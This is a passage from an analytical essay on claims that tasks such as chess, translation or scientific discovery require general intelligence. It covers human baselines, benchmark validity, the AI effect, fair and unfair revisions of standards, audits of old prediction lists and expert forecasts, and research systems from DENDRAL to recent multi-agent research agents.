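The verdict also depends on which people the machine is compared with. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that nobody can score "better than a human" until someone specifies "which human, at what", since the typical adult, the educated adult and the expert all set different thresholds. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the machine. This works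 for packing a suitcase or explaining a joke, but makes little sense for translation from Japanese, where most of the sample would score zero. Losing to the best person alive doesn't rule out general intelligence, since almost everyone has it and almost nobody could beat Kasparov at chess.

Even a well-chosen group of people may work under different conditions from the machine. According to the blog post *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, people in METR's study failed if they did not finish within eight hours, while the models had no time limit. METR also calculated how long each task took using only the people who succeeded, which makes the tasks look shorter than if everyone who tried were included. The difference in time limits makes the models look better compared with people, but the shorter task times probably make them look worse. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*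 (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how much time they had and how their test differed from the machine's.

How much help to allow a machine is harder to settle. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls a dinner with a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel replies that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their job, and then another for the next laboratory's slides. Machines can already do most of the pieces of many jobs if the standard allows special training for each piece, but far fewer if it requires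 them to learn on the job as a new employee does.

### What benchmarks leave out

People usually settle these questions by pointing to a benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, meaning that a score is good evidence about the ability the test is named after. About 53% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 32% compared the models with a human baseline. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

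Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a 100-question test, a model with a true accuracy of 90% can easily score anywhere from 84 to 96, so a three-point lead over the human baseline may be luck.

A benchmark's questions can make its scores misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't predict how a model would do with awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are more cautious about using it as a test of logical reasoning. Models also did significantly worse on new questions like those in GSM8K, probably because the original questions had leaked into their training data.

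A benchmark can lose its value even if its test items never leak. Researchers keep the methods that raise the score, so over the years those methods come to fit the test, even if everyone acts in good faith. A developer could also speed this up deliberately. *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of many of METR's tasks are public and that only six of the tasks behind one version of the time-horizon chart took people two to four hours. Most of the six came from cybersecurity contests, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training it on such contests, even if the test items themselves were secret.

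### The AI effect

After a machine succeeds at a task, people often decide that the task never took intelligence, a habit called the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck, quoted in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, described a "chorus of critics" who responded to each new success by saying "that's not thinking". The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they call it just computation.

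The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler's *CV* gives the original wording, from about 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation turns a remark about people into one about the name of a research field. Tesler argued that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so for them anything a machine or an animal can do has to be something other than intelligence.

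An experiment by Monin and Santoro gives this some support. According to Stanford's business school, about 800 people read an article about either AI or trees and then rated how essential 20 traits are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that machines seem to lack, such as personality and morality. The support is indirect because people rated how essential the traits are to being human, not to being intelligent.

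Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that sceptics say machines lack whichever mental abilities seem problematic at the time. In the 1940s they said machines could not have purposes, in the 1950s that they could not be intelligent, and in the 1960s that they might solve problems but could never really learn. Newell helped write some of the programs in question and admitted to being a partisan.

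When people say that a task a machine has mastered didn't need intelligence after all, which is known as the AI effect, they are mostly conceding that they were wrong about what the task required. Hofstadter made this concession when he decided that chess didn't require thought. It is a problem if someone who has conceded chess then makes the same claim about Go, just as confidently, without asking why they were wrong about chess.

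People who claimed that a task requires general intelligence can also keep that claim after a model succeeds by saying that the model has general intelligence. Some researchers now think that today's models do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, which argues that generally intelligent systems exist "by reasonable standards". *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* replies that this argument depends on redefining artificial general intelligence (AGI).

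Aguilera Briones tested how much the definition of AGI matters by assessing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on performance. It failed under definitions based on a system's range of mental abilities or on how efficiently it learns, and it could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence about jobs. One person chose and scored all the definitions, but the results clearly differ between them.

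### When changing the standard is fair

Chollet thinks that complaints about the AI effect rest on a confusion. A person can become very good at chess only by being good at learning in general, so skill at chess is evidence of a person's intelligence, but a chess program's skill comes from its programmers' intelligence. On this view, people who stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence in machines had learned that chess skill is evidence of intelligence in people but not in programs.

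Patel makes a similar case about general models. If he had been shown Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, and he concluded that his idea of what such work requires had been too narrow. *The AI Progress Paradox* attributes such surprises to the way solving part of a problem reveals the rest of it. Until cars could drive themselves under ordinary conditions, engineers didn't have to worry much about what a car should do when emergency crews close off a street.

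These are good reasons to revise a standard, but anyone who wants to protect a conclusion can give them too. The essay *Summits and Goalposts*, borrowing from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, proposes that a fair revision makes a new prediction that could turn out to be false. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding smaller circles to their model to fit what they had already seen. But when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, later astronomers proposed an unknown planet and calculated where it should be, and an observer found Neptune there.

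A comment on the forum post *Alice* adds Lakatos's distinction between two ways of dealing with a counterexample. One can exclude it by adding conditions to the definition, for instance by saying that Deep Blue wasn't *really* playing chess, or one can work out which assumption it refuted and restate the claim. In 1997 a careful sceptic could have said that fast search was enough for chess, but that general intelligence would still be necessary in games where search is hopeless without good judgment. That was a fair revision because it implied a prediction about Go, which AlphaGo later showed was wrong.

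*Summits and Goalposts* treats the successive versions of ARC as fair revisions too. Each came with a risky prediction that models which had mastered the previous version would struggle with the new one. But since the ARC Prize Foundation says that no score on the third version would prove general intelligence, scores on the series can't refute anyone who denies that machines have it.

It also helps to ask whether people would meet the new standard. A critic who dismisses a translation model over one absurd mistake, but would forgive a professional translator for the same one, is demanding a level of reliability that people don't have either.

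### Settling the standard beforehand

In medicine and psychology, researchers often preregister a study by publishing what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they collect the data. Researchers could register claims about AI in the same way. Forecasting sites already come close, because each question needs resolution rules that specify what will count as a yes, by what date and according to whom.

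In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry fell one point short of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with human help and days of extra time. If they had scored one more point, forecasters who had asked only whether an AI would "win gold by 2025" would have had to argue about whether the result counted. A rule about time limits and human help, set in advance, would have settled the question.

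Deciding whether an AI has met a goal requires a criterion as well as a judge. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that under an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, an expert panel must verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, and raises the question of how the panel is supposed to decide. Aguilera Briones recommends fixing the threshold beforehand, recording every change to it and applying changes only to later results.

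Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) want a more basic remedy, a theory of tasks. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, they complain that people choose tasks for AI case by case, without knowing how one task relates to another. An aircraft engineer can change the wind speed in a simulation and know what the change means, but nobody can say in comparable terms how much harder translation is than Go. The theory would break tasks into parts, predict how hard combinations will be, and account for time, energy and the consequences of errors. One measure they propose is the chance that random actions would succeed. For a door with four keys, only one of which works, that chance is 1 in 4, and for five such doors in a row it is 1 in 1,024. Their outline covers only physical tasks, and they describe the work as barely begun.

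Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, defines the difficulty of a task as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it, including the steps spent trying and checking alternatives. In base 2, a search of about a million steps gives a difficulty of 20, and one of about a billion gives 30. This separates finding a method from using it. AlphaFold 2 can predict a protein structure quickly, but finding a program that could do so took decades. Difficulty has no meaning until someone sets a tolerance for error, which determines what counts as acceptable. Neither theory can yet give a figure for a task like translation, but both make it obvious when a claim has left something out.

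Bar-Hillel came closer than most to a testable claim, since he said which translators a machine would have to match, but "the foreseeable future" is not a date. Someone who calls a task AI-complete should state in advance:

1. Whether they are making the requirement claim, the equivalence claim or the timing claim, with a date if it is about timing.
2. Where the test items will come from, whether an opponent may choose them, and how the testers will keep them out of training data.
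3. What share of complete jobs the system must get right, and whether any single error means failure.
4. Which people it has to match, and whether they will have the same time and tools.
5. How much money, special training and human correction the system may have.
6. How to tell whether a successful system has general intelligence, using evidence other than its success at this task.
7. Who will judge the result, and what result would make them withdraw the claim.

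## How the choice of examples distorts the record

Hardly anyone who called a task AI-complete wrote down in advance what would prove them wrong, so most of what people know about these claims comes from examples remembered afterwards. The usual examples are chess, Go, translation and a few others. Machines now do all of them, which can make it seem that anyone who says a task needs general intelligence is nearly always wrong.

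The familiar examples are a biased sample. Refuted predictions make better stories than ones that still stand, so people quote Hofstadter's 1979 speculation about chess far more often than the nine others on his list. Researchers also prefer to start with tasks that have a clear score. DeepMind chose protein structures partly because everyone would be able to see whether it had succeeded, which would not be true of foreign policy. Vague claims are never counted, because nobody can tell when a machine has solved a problem like dreaming.

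The AI effect biases the record the other way. Few people who dictate messages to their phones know that researchers once called speech understanding AI-complete.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose people have claimed that each of 20 tasks requires general intelligence, and that 12 of these claims have been refuted and 8 still stand. A writer collecting examples recalls each refuted claim with probability 0.9 and each standing claim with probability 0.3. On average, the writer recalls 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 refuted claims and 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 standing ones. Refuted claims then make up 10.8/13.2, or about 82%, of the examples recalled, though they are 60% of all the claims.

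The true odds that a claim has fallen are 12 to 8, or 1.5. Because fallen claims are recalled with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.3, the odds among recalled claims are three times as high, or 4.5. The same pattern of recall would make a record in which only a quarter of the claims had fallen look evenly split. Dividing the recalled odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, here 3, would correct the distortion, but nobody has measured those probabilities.

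Deep Blue refuted Hofstadter's claim about chess, however strong the selection bias is. The bias matters when someone uses the examples to infer a general rule or to make a prediction about the next task.

### Nine successes with one cause

The familiar successes are also not independent. Deep Blue won by search, and Watson combined dozens of hand-built scoring programs, but large neural networks trained on large amounts of data account for nearly all the others: Go, the Winograd schemas, naming objects, explaining photographs, passing for a person, the first ARC puzzles, translation, protein structures and mathematical proof. A sceptic who thought in 2010 that neural networks would never achieve much would have made nine wrong predictions because of that one mistake.

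If *n* observations all have correlation *ρ* with one another, they provide about as much information for estimating an average as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For nine successes with a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, that is 1.8 independent observations.

So the record is a good guide to tasks that resemble the nine, where a network can learn from plenty of examples or quickly check its own attempts, but a much weaker guide to tasks where it can do neither.

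### The lists of 1992 and 2012

A better method is to take a list made before the outcomes were known and check every item on it. In 2012, Yampolskiy named 15 problems as probably AI-complete, including the four areas from Shapiro's 1992 article. The Turing test, question answering and programming, which he treated separately, bring the total to 18.

In the table below, "fallen" means that machines do ordinary examples about as well as competent people, "standing" means that no machine is known to, and "untestable" means that nobody has given a usable standard. A fallen task may still require general intelligence, since general models did most of the fallen tasks. The verdict on speech draws on Levermore (2023), which checked old expert forecasts and was published by the research group AI Impacts. Asterisks mark Shapiro's areas.

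| Problem | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speech understanding | Fallen | Levermore judged transcription to be at human level by February 2023, and models can answer what they transcribe |
| Word-sense disambiguation (which kind of "pen"?) | Fallen | The best translation models choose correctly in ordinary text |
| Machine translation | Fallen | Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or beat professionals for ten of 15 language pairs in 2025 |
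| Question answering | Fallen | Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored experts on questions in their own fields in 2026 |
| Programming | Fallen | METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at 14.5 hours in 2026 |
| Turing test | Partly fallen | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, but a long test with expert judges is harder |
| Natural language understanding* | Partly fallen | The best model tested passed fewer than half the items in the Last Translation Benchmark in 2026 |
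| Vision* | Partly fallen | Models explain photographs, but GPT-5.5 failed about nine in ten tangled-rope and similar puzzles |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning* | Partly fallen | Models add proofs to Lean's library, but hold everyday knowledge in their weights, not as explicit statements |
| Common-sense knowledge | Partly fallen | Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on SimpleBench in 2025, against 84% for people |
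| Common-sense planning | Partly fallen | ARC Prize's 2026 results list GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, with its reasoning kept between moves, but the games have fixed rules, unlike daily life |
| Foreign policy | Standing | People still conduct it |
| Updating biomedical vocabularies | Standing | Nobody seems to have announced a machine that does this unaided |
| Software brittleness | Standing | KataGo kept losing to new attacks in 2024, despite training against them |
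| Problem solving* | Untestable | It covers every task there is |
| Judging a Turing test | Untestable | Against GPT-4.5 with its persona, human judges did worse than a coin, which leaves little skill to match |
| Dreaming | Untestable | Nobody has said what dreaming well would be |
| Ubiquitous computing | Untestable | This is a programme of building computers into everyday surroundings, not one task |

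Of the 14 testable problems, AI has solved five (36%). Including the partly solved ones raises the share to 79%. Whether to include them affects the result more than any single verdict, though a stricter grader could reasonably move programming or question answering down a row. People discussing how such claims have fared almost never mention the last seven problems in the table.

The 2012 list has its own biases. It consists mostly of problems that someone had already called AI-complete in print, and for two of them, machine translation and software brittleness, Yampolskiy cites only an online encyclopedia. It also leaves out chess, at which a computer had beaten the world champion 15 years earlier. But Yampolskiy chose the entries without knowing what would happen after 2012.

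Programming has changed the most. Yampolskiy wrote that no program could do it outside strictly restricted domains. One of his examples was the assignment "Write a program to play Tic-Tac-Toe". Students understand without being told that the computer should reply in less than a minute. Models now routinely handle such unstated requirements.

Programming was classed as AI-hard because an assignment could ask for a program that passes the Turing test. People have since written such a program, at least for the five-minute version of the test. In the strictest sense, programming will never be completely solved, because an assignment can also ask for a program that solves the halting problem, which is impossible.

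### Hofstadter's other nine speculations

Hofstadter's ten speculations make another list fixed in advance. He wrote them as questions and answers near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

| Question | His answer in 1979 | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will a program write beautiful music? | Yes, but not soon, since it will need emotions as complex as ours | Partly fallen |
| Will anyone program emotions in directly? | No, they will arise from how the program is organised | Untestable |
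| Will a thinking computer add fast? | Perhaps not | Standing: language models do sums far more slowly than the chips they run on |
| Will a chess program beat everyone? | Only one with general intelligence | Fallen in 1997 |
| Could someone make a program cleverer, or keener on baseball, by adjusting a few stored values? | No | Partly fallen: in 2024 Anthropic made Claude fixate on the Golden Gate Bridge by strengthening one internal feature |
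| Could someone tune a program to act like a particular person? | No, it will not be a chameleon | Fallen: a page of instructions gave GPT-4.5 a convincing new personality |
| Does a program have a "heart"? | At the bottom there are only trivial operations | Untestable |
| Will programs become superintelligent? | He didn't know | Untestable, since he made no claim |
| Will AI programs differ from people? | Yes, by more than most people differ from one another | Standing |
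| Will building one explain intelligence and consciousness? | Sort of | Untestable |

Two of the ten claims have clearly proved wrong, and two have held up rather well. The claim about music shows how hard they can be to judge. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum thread, quotes at length from a 2019 book by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who heard Hofstadter speak at Google in 2014. Hofstadter said of the music speculation, "I would have staked my life on it."

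Hofstadter later came across EMI, a program that composes in the style of dead composers. At the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play two mazurkas, one by Chopin and one by EMI, and asked the audience which was which. Many of the teachers there got them the wrong way round. Hofstadter was shaken. He could have defended his earlier view, since in 1979 he had allowed for "forgeries" that imitate the surface of earlier music, but nobody has said how to tell a forgery from beautiful music if experts can't hear the difference.

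According to Mitchell, Hofstadter's mistake about chess came from a good argument. Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong chess player, had persuaded him that experts recognise kinds of position at a glance, and that programs without this ability would never reach the top. Hearst was right about how people play, but by 2014 Hofstadter was calling his prediction about programs "dead wrong".

In Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview, Hofstadter went much further. He had once thought a machine even remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Now he thought machines might eclipse people soon, perhaps in five years or in twenty, and the idea frightened and depressed him. He was especially surprised that anything resembling deep thought could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction.

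He listed chess, Go, translation, answering difficult questions and writing poetry as goals that machines had reached. The list is another biased sample because it includes only successes, but this weakens his reasoning less than one might expect. Someone who expected machines to do none of these things for centuries has to reconsider after seeing them do all five, however many other tasks they still can't do.

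### Tasks that looked easy

A list of tasks that people called AI-complete contains only tasks they thought were hard, so it can show where they overestimated the difficulty but not where they underestimated it. Papert, for example, underestimated the difficulty of getting a computer to name cups and tools. He hoped to do it in a summer, and it took decades.

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known account of this opposite error in 1988. He observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve these skills, so they feel effortless to people even though they involve an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it hard because they are not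 very good at it.

In a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave robots an even chance of folding laundry as well as people within five and a half years. For machines that could both choose and prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, the median was fifty years. By Levermore's count, neither had happened by February 2023. Robots have since folded laundry in company demonstrations, though that doesn't mean they can do it as well as people. In November 2026, about ten years after the survey, Claude proved VP ≠ VNP and, with early guidance from a mathematician, the Riemann hypothesis, though people chose both problems.

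People call this pattern Moravec's paradox, and it may itself reflect a selective choice of examples. Tasks can be easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, which makes four combinations. Only two of them are surprising, and people remember those. People rarely cite sorting a short list, which is easy for both, or predicting earthquakes, which is hard for both. Language models have also weakened the pattern, since they are good at small talk, which people find easy and older programs could not do. The evolutionary explanation may well be right about seeing and moving, but it doesn't predict which task machines will learn to do next.

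### How accurate the forecasts were

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for machines with human-level abilities. The data did not support the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die. There was some truth in another joke, that AI is always about 20 years away, because dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common.

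Their best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. In 2016 AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced it to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so people such as Moravec and Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions, clear differences appeared, although the data are sparse:

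| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Selection probably explains part of this. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) found experts generally overconfident, but its sample may also be skewed, because a prediction can become famous by being spectacularly wrong.

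Surveys avoid some of these problems, because everyone answers the same questions and the researchers publish all the results. The 2016 survey, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, asked about 32 specific milestones. Levermore judged that ten had happened by February 2023, when the forecasts implied about nine. The total was close to the forecast, unlike in the stories about chess and Go, where progress repeatedly takes experts by surprise. Progress was faster than experts expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

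Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if every date had been one and a half times as far away, and about 0.29 if every date had been closer by the same factor.

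The experts got the overall pace about right, but their score is poor evidence that they knew which milestones would come first. Someone who gave all 32 milestones the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. Levermore thought the experts did show some skill at this, because randomly swapping their forecasts between milestones worsened their score to 0.31. But he did only one random swap, and the result is easy to beat because swapping attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks. His method also rounded most of the experts' probabilities down, which probably made their score worse.

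The verdicts also depend on which tasks laboratories chose to try. Respondents gave a median of four years for beating the best people at the video game Angry Birds, and it hadn't happened by 2023. But few laboratories have much reason to work on Angry Birds. The survey asked when a well-funded laboratory could do each task if it chose to, while Levermore could count only what somebody had publicly done.

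Later surveys gave earlier dates in many cases. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents surveyed in 2019 gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. The median answers that Levermore used put the 2016 survey's date at 2046, so the size of the shift depends on how one combines the answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), another survey led by Grace, the date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

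The wording of a survey question can change experts' forecasts. In the 2016 survey, respondents who were asked in what year human-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 40 years away. Other respondents were asked how likely such machines were within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%.

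## Does autonomous scientific discovery require general intelligence?

Several prominent scientists now doubt that a machine could discover something really new without a mind as general as a person's, much as Hofstadter once doubted that a program could beat every human at chess without general intelligence. They accept that machines can answer the questions people give them. Whether they are right depends on how much of science they mean. Narrow systems have already made discoveries on problems that people posed, but nobody has yet shown a machine running a whole research programme by itself.

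### Why discovery might need a general mind

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes the strongest version of the claim. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in arguing that nobody can extract an explanation from data. People guess at explanations and criticise the guesses, most of which are wrong. They also revise what they are looking for as they go, so the search has no "predetermined objective".

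According to Deutsch, every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design has come from narrowing their search to moves likely to win. A chess program's objective never changes, and the program can't invent a better game halfway through because its designers gave it no way to consider doing so. Deutsch concludes that developers who want general intelligence will have to give up their usual method of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

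This is a requirement claim, and Deutsch also comes close to claiming equivalence, since he thinks that anything able to create explanations is a person. A forum post, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, quotes his judgement that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. His claim explains that judgement, because better translation software isn't progress if only creating explanations counts.

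Deutsch's history of computer chess is right that pruning narrows a search, but programs that examined nearly every move beat more selective ones. A bigger weakness is his inference that a system trained on a fixed objective must have fixed aims. By his own account, the human brain evolved because preserving culture was useful, and the benefits of innovation played little or no part, yet the process produced innovative minds. A process that rewards one thing can therefore produce a mind that does another, and Deutsch doesn't explain why training a neural network could never do so.

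The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed to a test suggested by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Deutsch would be convinced that a future model had general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it picked that problem and how it solved it. But if he would attribute general intelligence to any system that passed, no result could show him that discovery is possible without it.

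In *The Einstein AI model* (Wolf, 2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, recalls getting top marks at school by predicting what examiners would ask, then finding as a doctoral student that he was a mediocre researcher who struggled to question what he had learned. Discovery can require such questioning, as it did for Copernicus, who had to contradict nearly everything he had been taught. Wolf thinks current training produces models that are similarly good at exams and poor at questioning what they have learned, and that benchmarks made of hard questions with known answers encourage this.

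Wolf's example of CRISPR suggests that a machine asking daring questions in 1990 would still have had to wait for experiments. Biologists found the CRISPR sequences in 1987 but didn't show until 2007 that they were part of a bacterial immune system. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes five years after that. Wolf writes that biologists had regarded CRISPR as an immune system since the 1980s and that 25 years passed before the proposal, but much of that delay was because the necessary experiments hadn't been done.

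Wolf's claim is mainly about timing. He expects no scientific revolutions until developers find a way to reward models for questioning what they have learned. Part of his case is out of date. He wrote that language models had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, and fourteen months later an OpenAI model used advanced number theory to disprove Erdős's conjecture about distances between points. But Wolf had expected elegant proofs and said in advance that they wouldn't count. In mathematics, he would be impressed by a connection that opened up a new area of research.

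As head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis proposed a similar-sounding benchmark for general intelligence. In an interview quoted in the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked whether a system that plays Go like a champion could have invented Go, or could have come up with relativity from what Einstein knew. This differs from claiming that scientific discovery requires general intelligence. Even if any general intelligence could invent theories, other systems might be able to as well, just as both people and pocket calculators can add.

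*The Einstein Test* turns the idea into a procedure in which developers submit their system's design and training method, and a committee then picks a historical breakthrough for it to attempt. The testers supply everything people knew before the breakthrough and remove all later knowledge. Preparing the data would be very difficult, because one overlooked textbook could give the answer away. Even a perfect version would be easier than the original discovery in one respect, because the test itself would reveal that there was something to find.

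### Tools, services and virtual scientists

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that nobody needs to build a general artificial scientist. He described research as a set of tasks, such as searching the literature or designing a molecule, each with a product and a limited budget. In his view, developers can build a separate AI service for each task, as well as services that develop new ones as new tasks appear. No single service needs long-term goals of its own, and people decide what to ask for.

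Whether Drexler's AI services would show that autonomous scientific discovery doesn't require general intelligence depends on whether the system is each service or the whole collection. Each service might be narrow, but a collection that can handle most intellectual tasks, and build a new service for an unfamiliar one, fits the usual definition of general intelligence. Drexler calls it that in his subtitle, *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*. His argument works better as a claim about safety, that people could have all these abilities without putting them in one agent with its own aims.

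The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes a related case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the main danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and recommends "tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. AlphaFold lacks generality, and a brilliant assistant that waits for instructions lacks autonomy. People could use both to look for new drugs. They would give up autonomous discovery, but Aguirre expects most of the benefits to remain.

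In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a much more general system, a virtual biologist that does everything a human biologist does, including designing experiments and directing people or robots to carry them out. He guessed that many such systems could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Wolf's essay was a reply to this idea of a "compressed 21st century". He predicted "a country of yes-men on servers" instead, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf just challenged Anthropic CEO's vision*.

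Amodei said that a general system would make discovery much faster, not that discovery requires one. He also expected slow experiments, scarce data and clinical trials to hold back even a genius. How much speed people would lose by choosing Aguirre's tools instead depends on how much of the total time goes to human decisions. If a two-year trial includes a week of human decisions, automating them saves about 1% of the time. If the experiment takes an hour on a computer, automating the same week of decisions saves nearly all of it.

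### Discoveries by narrow systems

Programs contributed to scientific research long before language models. Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and others began DENDRAL at Stanford in 1965. It worked out possible structures for an organic molecule from the fragments the molecule broke into. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, found new rules for how certain molecules fragment, and the team published them in a chemistry journal in 1976.

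BACON, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the late 1970s, used simple rules of thumb to look for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried their product. The table shows how these rules lead to Kepler's third law, where *D* is a planet's distance from the Sun and *P* is the length of its year, both relative to the Earth's.

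| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program tries the ratio *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. Because *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, the program multiplies those two terms and gets *D*³/*P*², which is constant.

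David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that people had done the hard part by giving BACON only the relevant columns of data. Kepler had to work out that he should compare distance and period, at a time when he also took seriously the idea that the planets' orbits fit around the five regular solids. The same objection applies to any Einstein Test whose organisers leave out too much of the irrelevant data.

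Adam, a robot that Ross King's group built to study yeast, carried out more of the scientific process. Biologists knew of some reactions in yeast but not which genes coded for the enzymes responsible. Adam used what was known about other species to guess a gene, then predicted how yeast without that gene would grow on particular nutrients. It then grew the yeast, measured the growth and compared it with the prediction. In 2009 the group reported that manual experiments had confirmed Adam's conclusions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls Adam the first machine to make novel discoveries through cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment.

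Adam could do nothing else, so it is a counterexample to the claim that discovery always takes general intelligence. AlphaFold 2 is another. A third is a neural network that MIT researchers trained in 2020 on about 2,300 molecules they had tested against bacteria. When they had it search a library of existing compounds, it identified halicin, a failed diabetes drug that killed several dangerous bacteria and cleared infections in mice. In all three cases, people had decided what sort of answer they wanted before the machine started.

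### The research agents of 2025 and 2026

Newer systems assign different parts of the research to several copies of a language model. Because these models are general, the systems' successes can't show that a narrow system would be enough, but the systems do show how much of the work people still have to do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) compares several of them on this measure, and the table below uses some of its entries.

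| System | What it did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Lab (2025) | Designed small antibodies against the COVID-19 virus | Set the agenda, fixed scripts, did the laboratory work | Two of 92 bound newer variants better than the originals |
| Co-Scientist (2025) | Proposed and ranked hypotheses | Set the goal, ran the experiments | Some suggested drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish |
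| Robin (2025) | Proposed treatments and experiments, analysed the data | Chose the disease, ran the experiments | A glaucoma drug helped eye cells in a dish to clear debris |
| Kosmos (2025) | Read papers and analysed data for up to 12 hours | Supplied the question and the data | Experts judged 79% of its statements accurate |
| AI Scientist-v2 (2025) | Had ideas, ran programs, wrote papers | Gave the broad topic, chose three papers to submit | A conference workshop accepted one |
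| Grounded autonomous research (2026) | Searched the literature, calculated, wrote a manuscript in six days | Chose the field, selected background knowledge, reviewed the work at set points | Automatic checks that the numbers were consistent |

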